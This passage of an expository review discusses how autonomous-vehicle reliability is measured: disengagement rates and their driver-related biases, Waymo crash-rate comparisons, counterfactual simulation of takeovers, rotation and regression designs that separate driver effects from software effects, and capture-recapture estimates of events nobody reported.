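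*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) argues that the disengagement rate can represent the reliability of the AI in a test vehicle, because either the system or the driver ends automated mode when it seems unsafe to continue. It describes a dataset with the exact date of each disengagement and each vehicle's monthly mileage from December 2017 to November 2019. An analyst can use such data to follow individual vehicles within one company, which avoids many of the problems of comparing companies. But the data can't show whether the driver changed, or became more tolerant of the system's driving.

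*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo disengagements. These models treat failures as random events whose rate changes as developers fix faults, and predict future failures from the past pattern. In the 2020 paper, the same team reported that the models forecast disengagements well, particularly after correction for past forecasting errors. A company could use such forecasts to plan how many more test miles it needs.

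Zhao and colleagues nevertheless reject the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety, because unnecessary takeovers and missed dangers distort it, and the distortion changes as the software improves and drivers adapt. They would accept a forecast as a starting point for a safety assessment if somebody first removed the spurious events from the log and added the missing ones.

The size of a change also matters. Dixit and colleagues report that Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the first reporting period, but about 0.18 towards its end. This sixfold fall is larger than the one in the illustrative example, where the driver and the reporting both changed a great deal, so better software probably explains part of it. Easier routes could have contributed too.

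Counting disengagements by the driver separately from those by the system can reveal changes that the total hides. DEKRA describes an analysis of California's reports for 2014 to 2019 in which system-initiated disengagements fell as companies drove more miles, while manual ones rose slightly. Drivers may have come to trust the system less, or they may have learned more about its limits.

### What happens without the driver

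A supervised fleet can have an excellent crash record even if the car drives poorly, because the safety driver corrects most failures before they cause a crash. In the model, the car makes f dangerous failures per 1,000 km, and a driver who catches a fraction h of them leaves (1 − h)f uncorrected. Removing a driver who catches 95% therefore makes uncorrected failures 20 times as common. If the driver catches 90%, the factor is 10.

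Brad Templeton's essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that human drivers have a police-reported accident about once every 500,000 miles. Suppose a supervised fleet matched that rate, its cars caused all of its crashes, and its safety drivers prevented 95% of the crashes the cars would otherwise have caused. Without safety drivers, the same cars would crash once every 25,000 miles. In practice the increase would be smaller, because other people cause many crashes and a safety driver can do little to prevent those.

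Templeton also describes a possible "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make its supervisors complacent but not good enough to drive without them. Suppose, in the model, that dangerous failures fall from 2 to 1 per 1,000 km while the share that drivers miss rises from 5% to 15%. Uncorrected failures then rise from 0.10 to 0.15 per 1,000 km, so under supervision the improved car is more dangerous to the public than the earlier one.

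Supervised testing can also make a car look worse than it would be in driverless service. Companies try new software and unfamiliar roads with a safety driver first, and can keep driverless cars to places they already handle well. A supervised car can also hand control to its driver when the system can't handle a situation, while a driverless car has to deal with it on its own, often by stopping.

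Crash reports offer some evidence of how much safety drivers prevent. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind IIHS's finding that Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers, also covered supervised cars and other companies. Among crashes that somebody might have reported to the police, the automated car struck the other party in 1 of 41 with a driver in the vehicle, compared with 17 of 105 in driverless operation. One would expect this difference if safety drivers mostly prevent the crashes that the car would have caused.

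But this evidence is weak. Another 12 crashes involved both a driver in the vehicle and a remote operator, and the car struck the other party in three of them. If these count as supervised, the car struck the other party in 4 of 53 supervised crashes, and chance could explain the difference from driverless cars. The supervised and driverless crashes also came from different companies, years and places.

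### Crash rates as an alternative

Researchers can measure crashes directly for cars that already drive without anyone at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. The three researchers read the crash descriptions to decide which Waymo crashes a person would have reported to the police. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

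| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 50 million miles | 222 billion miles |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

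The result depends on the researchers' judgement, just as an intervention count depends on who labels the events. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 372 reported crashes, and Teoh and colleagues counted 64 of them as possibly reportable to the police. Counting all 372, including small bumps, would give 7.4 crashes per million miles. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if about 139 of the 308 excluded crashes had been serious enough to count. An error that large seems unlikely, since the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

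Other differences between the two groups are harder to remove. Waymo drove only in parts of each urban area, while the human figures cover all of it, including Oakland in the San Francisco region. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why so few people were injured. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so doing better than that average doesn't necessarily make a car safe.

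The study provides little evidence about deaths. There were none in the Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none over that distance. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers.

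A company that still uses safety drivers can't measure its driverless crash rate until it removes them. Even then, the first results are imprecise. One crash in the first million driverless miles would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.6 per million, which is worse than the human average.

No one can yet test whether supervised disengagement rates predict driverless crash rates across companies. The test would require both rates for several companies, but Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the others do not publish enough mileage data. In 2019 Cruise reported almost as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Its driverless cars later had 41 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly reportable, but without the cars' mileage, nobody can tell from the study whether their crash rate was high.

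Waymo's record suggests that disengagement rates and crash rates can diverge. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, the company reported 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles in 2020, or one every 29,945 miles. In 2025 the figure was one every 19,234 miles, a rate 56% higher. The increase is just small enough that chance could explain it. Waymo may also have moved its easier driving into commercial service, which the reports left out, and kept its safety drivers for harder tests. Yet between those two years, its driverless cars covered tens of millions of miles with far fewer crashes than human drivers.

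## How can the bias be measured or reduced?

Better recording can recover events that nobody reported, and replaying takeovers in a simulator can show which were unnecessary. Neither method can show whether a falling number of takeovers comes from better software or from changes in the drivers, so a test team also has to plan who drives each software version and where.

### Recording events whether or not anyone reports them

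Tracking interventions by hand takes so much work that it usually covers only a short period. The shuttle operator Holo called its collection of data on safety drivers' manual actions "a very manual process" (Fridberg, 2022, *Human Actions Tracking*). One batch covered four days in July 2021, and another covered six full shifts that autumn.

A logger on the vehicle can do this continuously. Seegert and colleagues mention one that Gu, Iiduka and colleagues tested in 2024 on an automated bus on a public route in Fukaya, Japan. The bus ran Autoware, like the Munich car, and the logger recorded manual interventions automatically in real time. The test was meant to validate the logger, not to find out why the drivers intervened.

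*Introducing Flowride® Logger, an Onboard Data Collection Framework for Commercial Automated Vehicles* (Par, Peker and colleagues, 2024) describes a data logger on an eight-metre automated bus in Stavanger, Norway. The bus drives a 2.2 km route for six hours a day. Saving all the data the developers wanted would produce 73 megabytes per second, or about 1.6 terabytes a day, which is too much to send over an ordinary internet connection. The logger therefore holds the latest 20 seconds in memory. When a trigger fires, it saves those 20 seconds and the 20 that follow.

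The logger saves data when the safety driver takes over, when a remote or on-board operator intervenes, when the system detects an abnormality in its own operation, and when acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds a limit for passenger comfort. The comfort trigger does the most to reduce under-reporting, because it fires even if the driver doesn't intervene or write anything down.

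The logger lost no data on a randomly chosen day of service. Event-based recording used about a tenth of one processor core, while a second program, which recorded every trip continuously, used more than one core. In a separate test, data began to go missing when traffic reached 30% of the network switch's capacity. Par and colleagues did not test whether the triggers caught every event worth keeping.

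A trigger for close passes needs a measure of closeness, such as time to collision or post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. According to Seegert and colleagues, the threshold for a near miss is typically one second on both measures. California's new braking reports also use a fixed threshold, but only for braking by the automated system.

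Such triggers miss some errors. The car can't calculate its distance to a cyclist it hasn't detected, so a close-pass trigger is least reliable when the perception software is at fault. A car that drives smoothly through a red light on an empty street sets off neither a braking trigger nor a close-pass trigger.

Drivers can report some of these cases. According to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing automated-vehicle data with the public, companies usually ask safety drivers to log failures even when no takeover is necessary, such as when a car loses track of its position or detects an object that isn't there. This works only if the driver notices the failure, so driver reports and triggers complement each other.

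*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends recording the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed parts of a run separately, along with the reason for the takeover, the action the system proposed, the action that followed and the outcome. A run still counts as assisted if the robot misses a mug, a person corrects the robot by remote control and it then finishes the task. In a car, the proposed action would show whether the software was already planning to brake when the driver took over.

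Automatic triggers can also produce more events than people can sort. Hein built eight yes-or-no classifiers to replace manual sorting in Tartu. Such software applies the same standard to every event, but if the people who labelled its training data tended to blame the driver, its classifications will have the same bias.

### Replaying the takeover without the driver

Counterfactual simulation replays a logged event to estimate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Its main use is to separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. Google did this with the 69 driver takeovers in its first California report.

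According to the company's next report, Waymo (2016), the car automatically recorded the circumstances of each discretionary takeover and flagged it for review, and engineers also received the driver's feedback. The simulator predicted what the car and the people around it would have done without the takeover. It could also generate thousands of variations with slightly different timings, speeds and angles, which can show, for example, that a harmless event would have been a collision if a cyclist had arrived half a second earlier.

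Waymo reported that the rate of takeovers needed for safe operation had fallen by 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13 per 1,000 miles. Chance could explain a fall of that size, because the rates are based on few takeovers: 69 in the first period and about 80 in the second, when its cars drove 50% more miles.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, give a fuller account of the method. Waymo's procedure has five steps:

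1. Give the self-driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and simulate how the car would have continued.
2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision.
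4. Check again for contact.
5. Estimate the severity of any contact from the object hit, the speed and the angle.

Waymo used the software version that was running at the time. A newer version would have done better, partly because engineers had used those same events to improve it.

Schwall and colleagues studied 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with a safety driver. They counted every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

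| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Injury possible, airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Of the 17 contacts that could have injured someone, 13 happened only in simulation because the safety drivers had prevented them on the road. An analyst who looked only at actual contacts would have missed those 13.

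Schwall and colleagues also report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. This is weak evidence of the car's safety because the denominator includes every routine switch to manual driving. Since the 29 contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. For the same year, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles in California, under a definition that excluded routine ones.

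The actual and simulated contacts together come to 7.7 per million miles, compared with about 3 for the actual contacts alone. If the simulations were right, 7.7 is roughly the rate the same cars would have had without safety drivers. Waymo drove only 65,000 miles without drivers in the study, with one contact, which is too little to check the prediction. Between 2021 and 2024, however, its driverless cars had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles, according to figures from Teoh and colleagues. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the cities, software and rules for what counts as a crash were all different.

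Even with a perfect simulator, the takeover count would still depend partly on the driver. If the company in the previous section's example had replayed every reported takeover in simulation and counted only the necessary ones, the rate would still have fallen from 1.8 per 1,000 km with the new driver to 1.4 with the experienced one.

Missed and unlogged events are not simulated. Schwall and colleagues partly compensate by also counting actual contacts, which include cases the safety driver failed to prevent. A near miss without a takeover is still left out, because it is neither simulated nor an actual contact.

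### What the simulator has to assume

The answer also depends on how other road users behave in the simulation. *DRARL* (2025), a paper on training driving software from disengagements, describes problems with two ways of simulating them. If the simulator replays their recorded movements, they can't react when the car behaves differently. If a model controls them, they may no longer do whatever caused the takeover.

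Waymo's procedure first replays recorded movements, and uses a model only if they lead to an overlap. The model can therefore rule out a contact found in the replay, but it can't detect one that the replay missed. Suppose a safety driver brakes and sounds the horn, and a cyclist stops. The cyclist still stops in the replay, so there is no overlap even if the car drives on. Without the horn, the cyclist might have ridden into the car's path.

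Small differences in assumptions can change the result. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), 18 metres apart, when the one in front brakes to a halt. Both cars brake at 6 m/s². If the second driver reacts after one second, the second car stops three metres behind the first. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, the second car hits the first at about 7 m/s (16 mph).

Waymo's published results use a single response for each situation, though Schwall and colleagues note that a range of responses is possible. Using only one can understate the risk. If ten takeovers each had a 30% chance of ending in a collision, the expected number of collisions would be three, but a model whose typical driver always reacts in time would count none.

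Sometimes the analyst has to guess another driver's state of mind. In one simulated event, a vehicle driving in the wrong lane late at night approached the Waymo car. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or fatigued and would not have swerved. That assumption is reasonable for somebody driving on the wrong side of the road, but a late swerve would have avoided one of the five most severe simulated contacts.

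The recorded images also no longer match what the car would see once it leaves its original path. Driving world models could fill this gap by generating video of what the car's camera would see on a chosen path. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on 186 cases in a simulator. The simulator could rerun each scene with the car behaving differently, which showed what the models should have predicted.

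In the clearest cases, a vehicle emerged from a side street shortly after the car changed its behaviour. The models received only the earlier images and the new path, and they tended to leave the vehicle out. On a scale where 0 means the event is missing and 1 means it matches the true replay, they scored 0.38 and 0.31 over all 186 cases. When they also received what the camera recorded afterwards, their scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

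If a developer used a world model in the first way, the model could therefore leave out the danger that made the driver take over, and the developer would conclude that the takeover had been unnecessary. The better method was tested for only one second after the change, with other road users following a fixed script, so it does not solve the problem of predicting how they would react.

Counterfactual simulation requires full recordings, the original software and a validated model of human behaviour. Waymo's behaviour models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the simulations with different assumptions.

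### Separating the driver from the software

A developer can separate the effects of drivers and software by rotating people across routes and versions. Four drivers, two routes and two versions would need four weeks:

| Driver | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Route 1, old | Route 1, new | Route 2, old | Route 2, new |
| B | Route 1, new | Route 2, old | Route 2, new | Route 1, old |
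| C | Route 2, old | Route 2, new | Route 1, old | Route 1, new |
| D | Route 2, new | Route 1, old | Route 1, new | Route 2, old |

Every driver uses both versions on both routes, and every combination of version and route is driven every week. A cautious driver or a difficult route therefore raises the intervention count equally for both versions. If all four drivers become more relaxed at the same steady pace, this also affects both versions equally, because each version's drives fall, on average, at the same point in the trial. The team should randomly assign people to the labels driver A, driver B and so on.

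A comparison group can help when the order of the versions can't be rotated. In the simulator study by Schwager and colleagues, for example, the adaptive version had to come second. A second group that kept driving the standard version would have shown how much interventions fall with familiarity alone.

Hiding the software version from drivers prevents a different bias. A driver who has heard that an update fixes left turns may wait longer before intervening at the next one, and the intervention count would fall even if the update did nothing. To check whether the version stayed hidden, the team can ask drivers at the end of each shift which version they think they had. If they are right much more than half the time, they can tell the versions apart.

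Hiding the software version from safety drivers makes testing less safe, because they don't know that version's particular weaknesses. The team would have to brief every driver on the known faults of both versions. If one version has a fault serious enough to need special vigilance, the team should not hide which version is running.

Most fleets can't run such an experiment all the time, but they can analyse ordinary shifts with a regression. For each shift i:

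- log(μᵢ) = log(Dᵢ) + α + uⱼ + β · mᵢ + ρᵣ + δᵥ

Here μ is the expected number of interventions, D is the distance driven in automated mode and α is a baseline. The terms u, ρ and δ represent the driver, the route and the software version. The variable m is the number of months the driver has served, and its coefficient β captures the learning effect. Because each driver has a separate term, β measures how individual drivers change over time, and replacing anxious drivers with calmer ones does not distort it.

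Because the regression uses logarithms, its effects multiply. If β is −0.10, interventions fall by about 10% with each month of service and are 45% lower after six months. If a new version has a δ of −0.22 relative to the old one, it cuts interventions by 20%. Six months of service and the new version would together cut a fleet's count by 56%, and without the regression its developer might credit the whole fall to the software.

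The regression can't reliably separate β from δ if drivers' experience and the software always change together, as they do when every car gets a new version each month. Keeping the old version on some of the cars for a while solves this problem. Hiring drivers at different times doesn't help, because the driver terms absorb the differences in starting date.

A negative β could mean that drivers have become better at judging the car or more careless. To tell which, the team could run the regression separately for needed and unnecessary takeovers, using labels from simulation. If only unnecessary takeovers decline with experience, the drivers are probably judging the car better. If needed takeovers decline too, with the version and route held constant, the drivers may be missing dangers.

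The data for this regression are easy to collect. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) describes an automated mail-delivery vehicle at the University of California San Diego. For every run in the summer and autumn of 2019, the team noted the safety driver, the type of interventions and the weather, and the vehicle recorded its own signals automatically. Such a record could support the regression if it also included the route, the software version and each driver's start date.

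In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) discusses a related problem with messages that prepare drivers to take control. Unless researchers record how the system decided when to send these messages, they may seem to help only because it sent them in easier situations. A test fleet can make the same mistake by giving new software to its most experienced drivers. Feng recommends randomised comparisons and testing models on people whose data were not used to build them. A team could test the regression this way by checking whether it predicts the counts for newly hired drivers.

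### Estimating what nobody recorded

Two incomplete records of the same events can give an estimate of how many events are in neither. Suppose that, over a month, drivers note 40 near misses, an automatic trigger finds 50, and 25 appear in both lists. The trigger found 25 of the drivers' 40, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all near misses, there must have been 50 / 0.625 = 80. The general formula is:

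- estimated total = (events in list 1 × events in list 2) / events in both

The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different events, which leaves 15 of the estimated 80 in neither list. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 67 to 92 for the total.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the trigger is equally likely to catch an event whether or not the driver notes it. For near misses, this is probably false. A violent stop is likely to set off the trigger and also to stay in the driver's mind, while both may overlook a mild swerve. The two lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low. The same counts of 40, 50 and 25 could arise like this:

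| | All events | Noted by driver | Found by trigger | In both | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Mild | 100 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 60 |
| **Total** | **125** | **40** | **50** | **25** | **60** |

The formula still gives a total of 80 events, which implies that 15 are missing, but there were 125 events and 60 are missing. If the team applies the formula to severe and mild events separately, it gets the correct totals of 25 and 100. This works only if the sources are independent within each group.

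The estimate can also be too high if the two lists overlap too little. This may happen when drivers mostly note things the trigger can't detect, such as the car smoothly running a red light, while the trigger mostly records events that happen when the driver is looking away. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the analyst doesn't recognise that five of the driver's notes describe events in the trigger's list, the overlap drops from 25 to 20 and the estimate rises to 100.

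Ecologists use this method to count animals, and public-health researchers have used it to estimate how many road injuries police records miss. The Porsche field study of assisted driving by Schwager and colleagues had two suitable records, drivers' voice notes and signals from the vehicle's internal network. The researchers merged them to get one complete set of interventions and did not estimate how many were missing. When an intervention had no voice note, they inferred the reason from the vehicle data if it was obvious and otherwise labelled it "unknown".

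The vehicle's log should record nearly every takeover, so there are few missing ones to estimate. The method is more useful for near misses without a takeover, because neither drivers nor triggers catch them all. It takes little extra work once both lists exist, but drivers must write their notes without seeing the trigger's list, or the sources will no longer be independent.

### Encouraging honest reports and checking them

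Seegert and colleagues recommend structured debriefs because a short one can recover what the vehicle's sensors can't record, such as when the driver first became uneasy and what they expected the car to do. The interviewer should ask before showing the driver a replay, because seeing the outcome could distort the driver's memory. At two minutes per takeover, debriefing all 30 Munich takeovers would have taken an hour. In the Porsche study, drivers intervened every 1.7 minutes, so the debriefs would have taken longer than the driving. A fleet with that many interventions would have to debrief a random sample.

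Drivers will be more candid if they can't lose their jobs over a report. In US aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. A test-fleet operator could similarly send drivers' reports to a safety team that has no say over pay or dismissal. The protection would need limits, since a company can't ignore a driver who watches television at the wheel.

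The company could test whether such protection works by comparing drivers' reports with the automatic triggers. In the example above, drivers noted 25 of the 50 near misses that the trigger found. If they note 35 of 50 once the protection is in place, with the same trigger and similar driving, they have probably become more willing to report. They may also have become more attentive, which would be just as welcome.

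The industry guide AVSC (2019) covers how companies should select, train and oversee test drivers. Oversight has to include reviewing recordings of the drivers, which Uber rarely did before the Tempe crash. Checking a few random minutes from every shift would have been an easy way to find drivers who regularly looked away, including those whose takeover logs looked normal.

Outside reviewers could check what a company leaves out of its published figures, but they would need access to the excluded events. In its 2016 report, Waymo listed 124 disengagements and said that its cars switched out of automated mode "many thousands" of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. If an auditor checked a random sample of 300 out of 10,000 excluded events and found no mistakes, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the exclusions were wrong. But 1% of 10,000 is 100 events, which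 would nearly double a published count of 124.

A larger sample would narrow this margin, and so would concentrating on the excluded events most likely to matter, such as those with hard braking or sudden steering. At least two reviewers should judge each event independently, because analysts can disagree about the same recording. The auditor should also sample stretches of driving with no takeover and no trigger. If reviewers find no near misses in 60 hours of such driving, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20 hours, or about two a week for a bus that runs six hours a day.
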